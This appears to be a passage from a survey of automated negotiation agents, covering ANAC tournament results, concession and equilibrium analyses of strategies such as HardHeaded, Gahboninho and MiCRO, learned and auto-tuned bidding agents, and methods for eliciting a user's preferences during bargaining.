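Two domains with strongly opposed interests, Nice or Die and Energy, separated the agents most. Nice or Die has only three possible deals. One gives both sides 0.3, and each of the other two gives one side 1 and its opponent 0.16. In Energy, an electricity distributor and a large customer bargain over cuts in consumption, with 390,625 possible deals. In the other six domains, the worst agent earned about 80% or more of what the best one did.

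HardHeaded had the top score in only three domains, including a tie in Nice or Die. More than half of its overall lead over IAMhaggler2011 came from Nice or Die, where IAMhaggler2011's average was exactly the score for the equal deal. ValueModelAgent came first in Grocery but last overall, probably because it never accepted an offer worth less than 0.7. In Nice or Die, only its favourite deal met that threshold.

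### When stubbornness pays

Baarslag and colleagues measured how far each agent was willing to go with a concession rate:

concession rate = (1 − m) / (1 − y)

Here m is the lowest utility the agent asks for during the negotiation, and y is the utility it would get from the opponent's favourite deal. The rate is 0 if the agent never moves from its best bid and 1 if it offers the opponent's favourite deal. In the buyer and supplier example, y is 0 for the buyer, so a buyer that concedes as far as low/slow/short has a rate of 0.4.

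They measured these rates against a linear conceder and against a hardliner that only repeated its best bid:

| Agent | Against the linear conceder | Against the hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Gahboninho | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

HardHeaded doesn't need to recognise a soft opponent to do well against it, because its demands stay high for most of the negotiation and the linear conceder makes an acceptable offer before those demands fall. Across all the agents tested, including some simple benchmarks, differences in concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in earnings against the linear conceder, and the agents that conceded least earned the most.

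Against the hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to earn more, but concession rate accounted for only 20% of the variation in earnings. An agent that concedes most of the way still gets nothing, because the hardliner accepts only its own favourite deal.

Suppose the buyer in the example rejects any deal worth less to it than low/fast/short, which is worth 0.9 to the buyer and 0.5 to the supplier. If the supplier gives way before the deadline, the buyer gets 0.3 more than it would from low/slow/short, at the supplier's expense. If the supplier instead insists on at least 0.8, no deal satisfies both and each gets nothing.

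The finalists' scores against each other show the same pattern. This table gives the average score of the agent in each row:

| | Against HardHeaded | Against Gahboninho | Against IAMhaggler2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.913 |
| Gahboninho | 0.574 | 0.713 | 0.912 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.776 |

Two copies of IAMhaggler2011 earned 1.55 between them. HardHeaded and IAMhaggler2011 together earned almost as much, 1.52, but HardHeaded took 0.913 of it. Two copies of HardHeaded together earned only 1.15 and never reached a deal in Energy.

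Among the finalists, TheNegotiator did best against HardHeaded, scoring 0.651. It makes its large concessions in the last seconds, so it can usually avoid ending without a deal. So HardHeaded did well because enough of its opponents accepted a poor deal rather than none.

### Would entrants gain by switching?

A tournament includes one copy of each agent, but a successful agent would attract imitators. Baarslag and colleagues therefore asked whether any entrant would gain by switching to another finalist's strategy. They used the average scores for every pair of strategies, including each strategy against itself, to calculate the results of tournaments with other mixtures of agents. A mixture is stable if no single agent can make a statistically significant gain by switching.

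For a single negotiation between two agents, no pair of strategies was stable. Agent K2 did best against Nice Tit for Tat, Gahboninho did best against Agent K2, and Nice Tit for Tat did best against Gahboninho. Repeated switching always led into this cycle, which doesn't include HardHeaded.

An eight-agent tournament can have 6,435 different mixtures of the eight strategies. Only one was stable, with seven agents using Gahboninho and one using Nice Tit for Tat. A series of best switches led to that mixture from 37% of the starting mixtures. From the other 63%, switching led to an endless cycle of mixtures in which the HardHeaded agents scored highest. When agents could choose only among the top three strategies, 92% of starting mixtures led to a tournament of eight Gahboninho agents.

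Baarslag and colleagues concluded that Gahboninho was the most robust strategy. It had won the qualifying round, scoring 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708, when there were more weak opponents to exploit.

However, the result depended on the domain. In Energy, every starting mixture led to seven Gahboninhos and one HardHeaded. The HardHeaded earned the most, but a second one would have earned less than the Gahboninho it replaced. In Grocery, where many possible deals are bad for both sides, 54% of the starting mixtures led to eight copies of IAMhaggler2011, which explores more widely and adapts more readily.

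This analysis covers only switches among the eight finalists. A new strategy designed to exploit Gahboninho might upset a mixture that was stable in 2011.

### DoNA's second place

The 2014 ranking did change when the opponents and domains changed. That year's competition used nonlinear utilities and huge domains. DoNA, from Bar-Ilan and Ariel universities, came second of ten finalists for individual utility, with 0.742. It chose among preset strategies using only the domain's reservation value and discount factor.

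Aydoğan and colleagues then ran five of the leading finalists against each other in 108 newly generated scenarios, for a total of 21,600 negotiations. Gangster, which had been third, came first with 0.543, and the original winner, Agent M, came second with 0.511. DoNA came last with 0.353, well behind E2Agent's 0.478.

DoNA averaged only 0.261 in the largest domains, compared with 0.431 in domains with ten issues. Its rules aimed for a satisfactory deal rather than the best one, and Aydoğan and colleagues thought this hurt it more as the utility functions grew more complex. The rerun changed the opponents as well as the scenarios, with DoNA facing four strong agents instead of nine mixed ones, so it is unclear which change lowered its score more. The original ranking was also fragile, since DoNA had finished less than 0.002 ahead of Gangster.

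### How MiCRO works

Dave de Jonge, who designed Gangster, later questioned whether the standard domains could distinguish good strategies from adequate ones. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022), he tested the domains with a very simple strategy called MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), which has no opponent model, machine learning or settings to tune.

Before the negotiation, MiCRO lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. It then counts the different offers it has made (m) and the different offers it has received (n), and follows these rules:

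1. If m is no greater than n, it prepares to propose the next deal on its list.
2. If m is greater than n, or the next deal is worth less than its reservation value, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
3. It accepts an incoming offer that is at least as good as the lowest bid it is currently willing to make, as long as the offer meets its reservation value.

MiCRO therefore needs only a ranking of the deals and not their exact utilities. If the buyer and the supplier in the example both use it, the negotiation runs as follows:

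| Round | Buyer's offer (value to buyer) | Supplier's reply (value to supplier) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low/fast/long (1.0) | high/slow/short (1.0) |
| 2 | low/fast/short (0.9) | middle/slow/short (0.9) |
| 3 | low/slow/long (0.7) | low/slow/short (0.8) |
| 4 | middle/fast/long (0.7) | high/fast/short (0.7) |
| 5 | low/slow/short (0.6) | accepts |

The buyer refuses low/slow/short in round 3 because its own next bid is still worth 0.7. In round 5 it proposes the same deal, and the supplier accepts because the supplier's own next bid would be worth only 0.6.

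The agents reach the Nash point here partly by luck. Middle/fast/short is also worth 0.6 to the buyer. If the buyer had listed it first, the supplier would have accepted it, and both sides would have received 0.6. With even a rough opponent model, the buyer would have avoided this risk.

MiCRO is hard to exploit by refusing to move. If the supplier only repeats high/slow/short, the buyer makes two different offers and then stops, so it never goes below 0.9 and neither side gets a deal.

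### Were the domains too easy?

De Jonge ran MiCRO against top agents from several ANAC competitions and found that it matched or beat most of them. He concluded that the traditional domains, with two agents and additive utilities, may be too simple to show the value of sophisticated opponent modelling. He offered MiCRO as a benchmark for domains and strategies, not as an agent for practical use.

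Earlier results support his suspicion. In Baarslag's tests of opponent models, even perfect knowledge of the other side's preferences added little to an agent's average score. Baarslag and colleagues also noticed that most teams in 2011 submitted fairly small domains where both sides could do well. Agents could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, enough to find good deals by random search, so the researchers suggested a minimum delay between offers.

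MiCRO's competition record is mixed. It came ninth of 19 in 2022, when agents could learn about named opponents from earlier encounters, and second of 15 in 2023. ChargingBoul, which classified its opponents, came second in 2022, so modelling opponents may have helped even in these domains. Shymanski cites MiCRO to show that simple bidding rules can be effective, but de Jonge draws a different lesson from it.

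A later game-theoretic analysis nevertheless found that MiCRO formed the best equilibrium among the 2022 entries. As with Gahboninho in 2011, the agent with the highest average score was not the one its rivals had most reason to adopt. MiCRO loses points by refusing to yield to tough opponents, but its refusal also reduces what those opponents gain by being tough.

MiCRO's success also depends on conditions that real negotiations may not meet. It has to list and rank every deal, which is impossible in domains as large as those of 2014. It also needs many rounds, because with only 20 offers in a domain of 1,600 deals, it would never get beyond the best 20 on its list. And because it counts offers without measuring how much each one concedes, an opponent with many deals that are nearly perfect for itself could keep making new offers while giving up little, as MiCRO moved down a list that lost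 value faster.

### MiCRO with three parties

Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, extended the strategy to negotiations in which every party has to accept the deal. The new version matches the opponent that has made the fewest new offers. If it matched the one that had made the most, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding in reply to each other while a stubborn third party waited for a deal that suited it.

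This rule alone could cause a deadlock. Suppose the second agent is the only one due to make a new offer, but it prefers to accept an old offer that the first agent has just repeated. If the third agent rejects that offer, no agent's count has changed, and the same thing can happen in the next round. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting a newly accepted offer the same way as a newly proposed one.

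They tested MiCRO with the winners of three ANAC competitions that had used three-party negotiations, in ten domains from 2015. Every combination of three agents took part, including several copies of the same agent, and the agents swapped utility functions so that none had a lasting advantage:

| Agent | Average utility | Utility when a deal was reached | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
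| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 (2018 winner) | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. Atlas3 almost always reached a deal but earned the least. PonPoko got slightly better deals than MiCRO but failed to reach a deal more often.

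Two combinations were stable, one of three MiCROs and one of three PonPokos. The MiCROs earned 0.837 each and the PonPokos 0.746. A MiCRO that switched strategies would have lost at least 0.078. The PonPoko equilibrium is much less certain, because a PonPoko that switched to MiCRO would have lost only 0.0025. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues counted any difference as a reason to switch or stay, whereas the 2011 analysis required a statistically significant gain.

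MiCRO did not win against every pair of opponents. A second MiCRO earned 0.631 against one MiCRO and one PonPoko, less than any of the other three agents would have. Atlas3 and AgreeableAgent2018 were seven to ten years old when tested, so the results show that MiCRO competes well with past winners, but it may not do as well against newer multi-party agents.

### How much did the agents leave on the table?

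Researchers often measure how inefficient an outcome is by plotting the two sides' utilities and taking the distance to the nearest Pareto-optimal deal. In the example, middle/fast/short is 0.2 from low/slow/short, because switching to that deal would raise the supplier's utility by 0.2 and leave the buyer's unchanged. If the negotiation fails, both sides get zero utility, which is a distance of 1.

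In the 2014 rerun, Agent M's outcomes were on average 0.112 from the Pareto frontier (the deals that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other) and 0.163 from the Nash point. Gangster and WhaleAgent were close behind, at 0.117 from the frontier and about 0.18 from the Nash point. DoNA's outcomes were 0.349 from the frontier and 0.434 from the Nash point. These averages probably include failed negotiations, so they don't measure only the quality of completed deals.

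Baarslag and colleagues did not report such distances for the 2011 outcomes, but their scores allow a rough estimate for two domains without a discount factor. In Car, where both sides could get nearly everything they wanted, the Nash point would have given them an average of at least 0.935. The finalists averaged 0.895, about 96% of that. In Energy, where one side had to give way, the Nash point would have given an average of at least 0.687, but the finalists averaged only 0.477, or 69%.

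An unequal deal can have a higher total than an equal one. In Nice or Die, the equal deal gives each side 0.3, for a total of 0.6, while either of the unequal deals totals 1.16. An agent that insists on its favourite deal therefore raises the total if its opponent yields, but the opponent gets 0.16 instead of 0.3.

ANAC's main prize depends on an agent's own average utility, so an agent gains nothing by improving a deal for its opponent unless that makes agreement more likely. In 2014, DoNA placed second for individual utility but eighth for social welfare. In that final, agents with higher social welfare also reached more agreements and had outcomes closer to the frontier. Agent M won the prizes for both individual utility and social welfare, so an agent can achieve a good joint result without lowering its own score.

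Baarslag and colleagues considered ranking agents by the number of negotiations in which they beat their opponent. They rejected the idea because an agent could then win by reducing its own utility, as long as it reduced the opponent's more. For example, it might delay a deal on purpose in a domain with a discount factor.

The 2011 ranking also left out negotiations between copies of the same agent, which helped HardHeaded because its own copy was the kind of opponent it did worst against. If each finalist's average had included its score against its own copy, HardHeaded would have fallen to 0.727 and Gahboninho would have won with 0.736.

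## Can an agent learn its bidding strategy?

HardHeaded's designers tuned its concession curve on sample domains before ANAC 2011, and most ANAC entrants still choose their agents' settings by trial and error. A program can do this tuning for them. It can also learn what to bid through reinforcement learning, which uses thousands of practice negotiations to find the actions that score highest.

### Learning with a table

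An agent that learned a separate response to every possible offer would need an enormous amount of practice, and what it learned in one domain would be useless in another. *RLBOA* (Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by describing each bid only by its utility to the learning agent. It divides utility into ten equal bands and time into five periods. The agent's state consists of the bands of its own last two bids and the opponent's last two bids, plus the current period. This gives about 10⁴ × 5 = 50,000 states, however many deals the domain contains.

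After its opening bid, the agent can only move up a band, move down a band or stay in the same one. Suppose the buyer in the running example has just offered low/fast/short, worth 0.9, and decides to concede. It has no deal worth between 0.8 and 0.9, so it skips that band and moves to the next, where low/slow/long and middle/fast/long are both worth 0.7. It then uses a frequency model to pick the one the supplier seems to prefer. The agent decides when to accept using the ordinary next-bid condition, so it learns only which band to bid in.

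It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of what each action a will eventually earn in each state s. After every action, the agent updates the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · (the highest Q in the next state)]

The reward r is zero until the negotiation ends, when it equals the utility of the deal. The learning rate α, here 0.15, determines how much one result changes the estimate, and γ determines the weight given to later rewards. If an estimate stands at 0.50 and the action leads directly to a deal worth 0.90, the new estimate is 0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.56. During training, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time so that it keeps discovering alternatives.

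Bakker and colleagues trained the learning agent against a Boulware agent, a linear conceder and two versions of averaged tit-for-tat. They used three domains, with 256, 3,125 and 46,656 possible deals, and gave each domain one pair of utility functions with mild conflict and one with strong conflict. Against the Boulware agent, the learner settled on a strategy after about 40,000 negotiations and achieved an average utility of 0.88, which was 0.41 more than an agent that bid at random. It had learned to open high and wait, which is the best reply to an opponent whose concessions depend on time when delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal.

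The results varied more when the learner faced all four opponents in a single scenario. It scored at least 0.70 against the time-dependent agents, but it got nothing in 4 of the 24 tests against the imitators, all in scenarios with strong conflict. An imitator concedes only after it receives better offers, and a small, competitive domain has few deals that are better for the opponent without moving the learner down a whole band.

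Bakker and colleagues tested the learner on the opponents and scenarios it had trained on, and compared it only with the random bidder. Their results therefore don't show how it would do against a competition agent or an unfamiliar opponent.

### Tuning a hand-built agent

Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, designed an agent by hand and automated only the tuning. Their Dynamic Agent has 13 settings, which control its bidding, its acceptance condition and its search through large domains. In one version, it proposes the deal with the highest value of

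F · u + (1 − F) · û, where F = δ · (1 − t^(1/e))

Here u is the deal's utility to the agent, and û is a frequency model's estimate of the deal's utility to the opponent. The parameter δ sets how much weight the agent gives its own utility at the start, and e sets how quickly that weight falls.

Testing a single combination of settings against 20 opponents in 56 scenarios would take up to 18.5 hours, because each of the 1,120 negotiations can last a minute. Renting and colleagues therefore used SMAC, a general-purpose tuning program that tries each combination on a few negotiations and drops poor combinations early. SMAC also predicts which untried combinations will do well, using features such as the size of the domain and how far the opponent usually concedes. Each tuning process used 1,200 hours of computing, split across 300 parallel runs.

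In 448 new pairings of opponent and scenario, the hand-tuned agent averaged 0.763. The three agents that SMAC tuned using the features averaged between 0.789 and 0.795, a gain of up to 4.2%. Those it tuned without the features ranged from 0.760 to 0.779, so SMAC sometimes did no better than hand-tuning. The best tuned agent also won a tournament against 16 others, scoring 0.795 to the runner-up's 0.756. When Renting and colleagues left that agent out, the top two scores differed by only 0.01%.

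The winning settings that SMAC found, which Renting lists, make the agent bid much more stubbornly than the hand-tuned ones do, with e at about 0.001 instead of 0.05. With a 60-second deadline, its bids hardly change until the last second. But its acceptance rule is lenient, and once 92.5% of the time has passed, it accepts any offer at least as good as the average of those it has recently received. The agent lost nothing by waiting because the researchers had removed discount factors and reservation values.

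### Choosing a strategy for each opponent

Any single set of settings is a compromise between different opponents. In *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Mixed-Motive Bargaining* (2022), Renting, Hoos and Jonker gave the Dynamic Agent several strategies to choose from. They built these strategies with HYDRA, a program that runs SMAC repeatedly and scores each new strategy by what it adds to the existing ones.

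Suppose the existing strategy earns 0.8 against one opponent and 0.3 against another, for an average of 0.55. A new strategy that earns 0.4 and 0.6 averages only 0.50. But an agent that chose the better strategy for each opponent would average 0.70, so the new strategy would score highly under HYDRA.

The agent must also predict which strategy will work best. Renting and colleagues trained a selector to predict this from features of the scenario and the opponent. In 448 new pairings, the best single strategy from training averaged 0.742, and a perfect choice among four strategies would have averaged 0.840. The selector averaged 0.784, which is a little under half of the possible gain, even though it had information about the opponents from earlier negotiations.

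The fourth strategy had added nothing in training, so the agent entered a tournament with the other three. It used the same strategy in its first two encounters with each opponent, to gather information, and after that the selector chose. Its average utility was 0.788, 6.2% more than with the single strategy. Its opponents' average utility also rose, from 0.560 to 0.627.

The runner-up, MetaAgent, scored 0.752 and also chooses among strategies, in its case those of earlier ANAC agents. These scores put the Dynamic Agent 4.8% ahead, but the paper gives a figure of 5.6%, which matches its lead over the third-placed agent. Fourteen of the Dynamic Agent's 16 opponents came from ANAC 2017, which involved bargaining among more than two parties, so specialists in two-party negotiation might have been harder to beat. Renting also notes that the agent cannot detect when its strategies have stopped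 working or when an opponent is exploiting it.

### One policy for domains of any size

Reinforcement learning could in principle replace the hand-built parts too, but a standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. A network built for the buyer's three issues could not handle a domain with ten. Renting, Moerland and colleagues solved this in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by representing each domain as a graph, a set of linked points called nodes.

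Each value has a node linked to the node for its issue, and each issue node is linked to one central node. The buyer's domain has seven values and three issues, so it needs 11 nodes. A domain with ten issues and ten values each has ten billion possible deals but needs only 111 nodes. The network applies the same calculation to every value node, so the number of parameters it has to learn doesn't grow with the domain.

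Each value node holds the value's score for the agent, whether the value appeared in each side's latest offer, and how often each side has offered it. The network combines this information across the graph and outputs either an acceptance or a counteroffer with a value for each issue. It has no separate opponent model or acceptance condition. Renting and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes successful actions more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions.

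The training domains were random, with 200 to 1,000 possible deals and a deadline of 40 rounds. After two million training steps, the policy did well in new domains against a Boulware agent, a conceder, a linear agent and a random bidder. Renting and colleagues then added agents from ANAC 2022 to the opponents and repeated the training and testing. The retrained policy scored much lower, even against the four simple agents.

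One likely reason is that the network receives only the latest offers and how often each value has appeared, which gives it little information about how an opponent's behaviour has changed over time. Renting and colleagues also point out that many competition agents play a game of chicken, refusing to yield until the deadline is close. To learn to outwait them, the policy would have to make a long series of apparently useless offers before one succeeded, and it rarely does so by chance.

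Li, Mu and Qi (2024), in *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation*, reduced what the agent has to learn. Their method, NegUCB, estimates how likely an opponent is to accept each bid and multiplies this by the bid's value to the agent. It also tries bids whose chances of acceptance are uncertain, to learn from the opponent's responses. The method assumes that a bid reveals information about the opponent without changing the opponent's state. This assumption fits an opponent that concedes as time passes better than one that imitates the agent.

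### Practising against the wrong opponents

*Pre-Trained Models and Fine-Tuning for Negotiation Strategies* (Kobayashi and Fujita, 2025) tested how well learned strategies carry over to new opponents. Earlier researchers had trained a separate policy for each opponent. Kobayashi and Fujita trained policies against 13 opponents in random order: seven time-dependent agents, two imitators and the ANAC winners of 2010, 2011, 2015 and 2019. Policies trained on this mix had a higher average than the separate policies in four of five domains. In a domain with 180 possible deals, for example, the averages were 0.678 and 0.628.

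Training against simple opponents helped much less against ANAC winners. Kobayashi and Fujita took policies trained only on time-dependent agents, or on those and the imitators, and trained them for another 100,000 steps against each winner. In all five domains, these policies scored lower on average than policies trained from scratch for 500,000 steps. In the largest domain, with 3,125 possible deals, they averaged 0.184 and 0.206, compared with 0.415 for those trained from scratch.

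Another policy trained against 11 opponents, including two ANAC winners, and then against HardHeaded. It scored 0.873 against HardHeaded in a domain with 384 possible deals, but zero in the two largest domains, where policies trained from scratch scored 0.630 and 0.290. Kobayashi and Fujita call this adaptability adequate, but the two zeros suggest it is unreliable.

Agents trained with reinforcement learning have competed well with hand-written ones when they had less to learn. Aydoğan and colleagues reported that SAC Agent, which learned only how fast to concede, tied with RUFL for first place in ANAC 2025. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also keeps structured offers but trains language models, which can send messages alongside them.

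### Learning during the tournament

ANAC 2022 let agents keep learning during the competition by storing data about opponents they would meet again. Because the domain changed every time, an agent could reuse only what it had learned about the opponent's behaviour.

DreamTeam109Agent won the prizes for individual utility, with 0.725, and social welfare, with 1.461. For each opponent, it sets the percentage of its best deals that it is willing to accept, and raises this percentage if earlier negotiations went badly. SuperAgent records the average value of an opponent's offers in each part of the negotiation and demands at least that much next time. Tjaronchery10Agent refuses to concede in its first few encounters with an opponent and starts conceding after three if this isn't working.

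Renting later reran the tournament with a corrected version of LuckyAgent2022, then ran it again while erasing every agent's data after each negotiation. Some agents' ranks for individual utility changed greatly:

| Agent | Rank with learning | Rank without learning |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 17 |
| SuperAgent | 4 | 2 |
| LearningAgent | 7 | 18 |
| AgentFO2 | 9 | 5 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 8 |

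Of the 11 agents that learned, five ranked higher with learning on, four ranked lower, and two, including first-placed ChargingBoul, kept the same rank. An agent's rank also depends on whether its rivals are learning. Renting notes that an agent that does badly without its data may have been too dependent on it.

Renting concludes that the learning agents outperformed the others. In the rerun, they averaged 0.67 in individual utility, compared with 0.62 for the eight agents that did not learn. But they averaged 1.26 in social welfare, compared with 1.35 for the others. The learning agents took a larger share of a smaller total, but learning may not be the only reason, because their designers may also have made them tougher in other ways. Agent007, which did not learn, had the highest social welfare. It reached a deal in 99% of its negotiations but came eighth in individual utility.

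What an agent has learned can also go out of date as its opponents learn. Renting extended the tournament to 1,000 encounters per pair and found that scores changed most in the first 400, so the competition's 50 encounters were too few for scores to stabilize. AgentFO2 did worse as the encounters went on.

Renting's game-theoretic analysis favoured MiCRO, which does not learn. Only MiCRO and SuperAgent were the best reply to a copy of themselves, and two SuperAgents averaged 0.767 each, compared with 0.820 for two MiCROs. Renting suggests that learning helps most against weak, exploitable opponents, and that the advantage may disappear when only strong ones remain.

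## How can an agent bargain for a user whose preferences it only partly knows?

Nearly all the agents described so far start with their owner's complete utility function, which few real owners could supply. A party-planning domain in ANAC 2020 has six issues and 3,072 possible deals. The agent needs six weights and 23 value scores if the owner's preferences are additive, and may need a separate number for every deal if they are not.

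Most people would find it easier to say which of two deals they prefer than to assign each a numerical value. An agent can estimate the user's utilities from such comparisons before negotiation begins, or it can question the user while bargaining. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* calls these offline and online methods. Asking users about their preferences is known as preference elicitation.

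### From a ranking to utilities

Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, start from a user's ranking of some of the possible deals. With additive utilities, each value adds a fixed number of points to a deal, equal to the issue's weight times the value's score. For the buyer in the running example, a low price adds 0.6. The agent doesn't know these points, but every comparison limits what they can be:

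(points of the preferred deal) + z ≥ (points of the other deal)

The slack z, which cannot be negative, measures how far an estimate violates the comparison. The agent uses linear programming to find the points that minimise the total slack. It also needs to know the user's favourite deal, whose points must add up to 1. Without that condition, it could satisfy every comparison by setting all the points to zero.

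Suppose the buyer ranks five deals from best to worst: low/fast/long, low/fast/short, low/slow/long, low/slow/short and high/fast/long. If a high price, slow delivery and a short warranty are worth nothing, the agent can infer that fast delivery matters at least as much as a long warranty, and that a low price matters at least as much as both together. The buyer's true points, 0.6 for a low price, 0.3 for fast delivery and 0.1 for a long warranty, fit this ranking, but so do 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Low/slow/short is worth 0.6 under the first set and 0.8 under the second, so the agent could misjudge how much the buyer loses by accepting it. The agent also learns nothing about the value of the middle price, which appears in none of the five deals.

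If the agent cannot reduce the slack to zero, Tsimpoukis and colleagues conclude that the user has made at least one mistaken comparison, but it may also be that the user's preferences aren't additive. In a simulated cooperative where households traded electricity, the researchers' estimates became accurate with very little information.

In ANAC 2019, agents received a ranking of a limited number of deals instead of a utility function. The organisers generated the rankings from complete utility functions, which they kept hidden and used to score the results. Of the 21 agents, the lowest-scoring, IBasic, averaged 0.32, less than half the average of the winner, AgentGG.

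Aydoğan and colleagues report that the leading agents estimated their users' preferences in different ways. AgentGG counted frequencies, much as HardHeaded does to model an opponent. SAGA, which came third, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate utility functions and keeps those whose rankings best match the user's. WinkyAgent used gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps. The agents also had different bidding strategies, so we can't tell from their final positions which estimation method was best. The published results don't include the same agents with complete preferences, so we also can't tell how much utility they lost by knowing only some of them.

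### When is a question worth asking?

An agent that can question its user during the negotiation has to decide whether an answer is worth bothering the user. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) treats each question as a loss of utility. In the model, a question reveals the exact utility of one deal. The agent may propose or accept only deals whose utility it knows, so it cannot agree to something worse than no deal.

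If the opponent accepts a deal with probability p, proposing it is worth

p·U + (1 − p)·α

where U is the deal's utility to the user and α is what the agent expects to get if the opponent refuses. Before asking, the agent doesn't know U, so this value is an uncertain number X. The agent calculates an index z for each deal it could ask about:

the average of max(X − z, 0) = c

The left side is the agent's average gain from learning X if it already had a deal worth z. The index is the value of z at which this gain equals the cost of the question. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index, if that index is above the value of the best option it already has, and then repeats the comparison. This rule gives the highest expected payoff in the model. The economist Martin Weitzman proved the same result in 1979 for a person who pays to open boxes with unknown prizes.

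Suppose the buyer's agent has time for one last move, each question to the user subtracts 0.05 from the final utility, and failing to reach a deal has a utility of 0. The supplier has already offered the first two deals in this table, so it would accept either. The agent treats every utility in each range as equally likely.

| Deal | Chance of acceptance | Possible utility to the buyer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
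| low/slow/short | 100% | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.72 |
| middle/fast/short | 100% | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.56 |
| low/fast/short | 50% | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.40 |

The first two deals have the same average utility, but low/slow/short has the higher index because it could be excellent, and the agent can turn to the other deal if it is poor. The agent asks about it and learns that it is worth 0.6. That is above 0.56, so the agent stops asking and accepts. The buyer's net utility is 0.55, since the question takes away 0.05. If the answer had been 0.3, the agent would have asked about middle/fast/short as well.

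The model treats the utilities of different deals as unrelated, which is wrong when preferences are additive. The low/slow/short deal satisfies the buyer only on price, so learning its utility reveals the weight of price and should change the agent's estimates for the other deals. Baarslag and Gerding suggest that asking about the weights directly could work better for users with additive preferences.

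They tested the rule in 200 random scenarios with ten possible deals each. It earned significantly more than four simpler ways of choosing questions when a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. At costs above about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and take the reservation value of 0.25. The agent knew the true probabilities from which the experiment drew the user's utilities, an advantage it would rarely have in practice.

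### Questions with partial answers

Users may not be able to give an exact utility even for one deal. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, let the agent ask easier questions, such as whether a deal is worth more than 0.7. Their agent can also propose deals it is still unsure about, using their average estimated utility. Before asking a question, it calculates

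value of the question = (average payoff of the best plan after each answer) − (payoff of the best plan now)

The agent builds each plan with the greedy method described earlier. It asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, if any does.

Suppose the buyer's agent has two bids left. It knows that low/slow/short is worth 0.6, and it thinks middle/fast/short could be worth anything from 0.4 to 1.0, with an average of 0.7. The supplier would accept the first with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.6. The agent could ask whether middle/fast/short is worth more than 0.7:

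| | Estimate for middle/fast/short | Bid to send first | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asking | 0.70 | middle/fast/short | 0.612 |
| After "yes" | 0.85 | middle/fast/short | 0.702 |
| After "no" | 0.55 | low/slow/short | 0.546 |

The two answers are equally likely, so the average payoff after asking is 0.624. The question is therefore worth 0.012, and the agent should ask only if the burden of asking is smaller than that. The question is useful only because a "no" would change the order of the bids. If low/slow/short were worth only 0.5, the agent would send middle/fast/short first whatever the answer, and the question would be worth nothing.

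In tests on three small ANAC 2012 domains, this agent did significantly better than one that asked no questions, as long as each question reduced its utility by less than 6% of the highest possible value. It also beat agents that chose the questions whose answers were hardest to predict. Those agents learned a lot about the user, but some of what they learned was about deals the opponent was unlikely to accept.

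The agent considers only one question at a time, so it may miss two questions that are useful only together. In the experiments, the opponent made no offers, the simulated users always told the truth, and the agent knew how likely each deal was to be accepted. The agent's calculation depends on how much a question bothers a person, but Baarslag and Kaisers left it to later work to determine this.

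### Paying for answers in ANAC 2020

Under the rules published by ANAC (2020), an agent received a partial ranking of deals that included its user's best and worst. The ranking covered 10 of the 36 deals in the smallest domain and 75 of the 3,072 in the largest. The agent could ask the user to compare another deal with a set of deals, but each question carried a penalty. The default penalty was 0.1, but the tournament used penalties of 0.01 and 0.001.

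Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan (2023), in *AhBuNe Agent*, give the results for the five finalists among the 13 entrants:

| Agent | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average utility | Cost of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 52% | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming Agent | 70% | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine Agent | 68% | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 54% | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
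| ANGELparty | 42% | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AhBuNe Agent estimates how much an issue matters from the user's ranking of deals, without trying to calculate exact utilities. For each value of the issue, it averages the positions of the deals containing that value. In one example with 20 ranked deals, the averages for the three kinds of music were 10.2, 8.7 and 9.8. These are close together, so music probably matters little to the user.

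The agent spends at most 0.05 on questions per negotiation. It asks questions at the start only if its ranking is very short. Every ranking in the tournament was long enough, so under its rules it saved its questions for the last 2% of the time. It then asked about the earlier offers in which the opponent seemed to have conceded most, so that it could propose the best of them. The answers were useful at that point because the opponent had already shown it would accept those deals.

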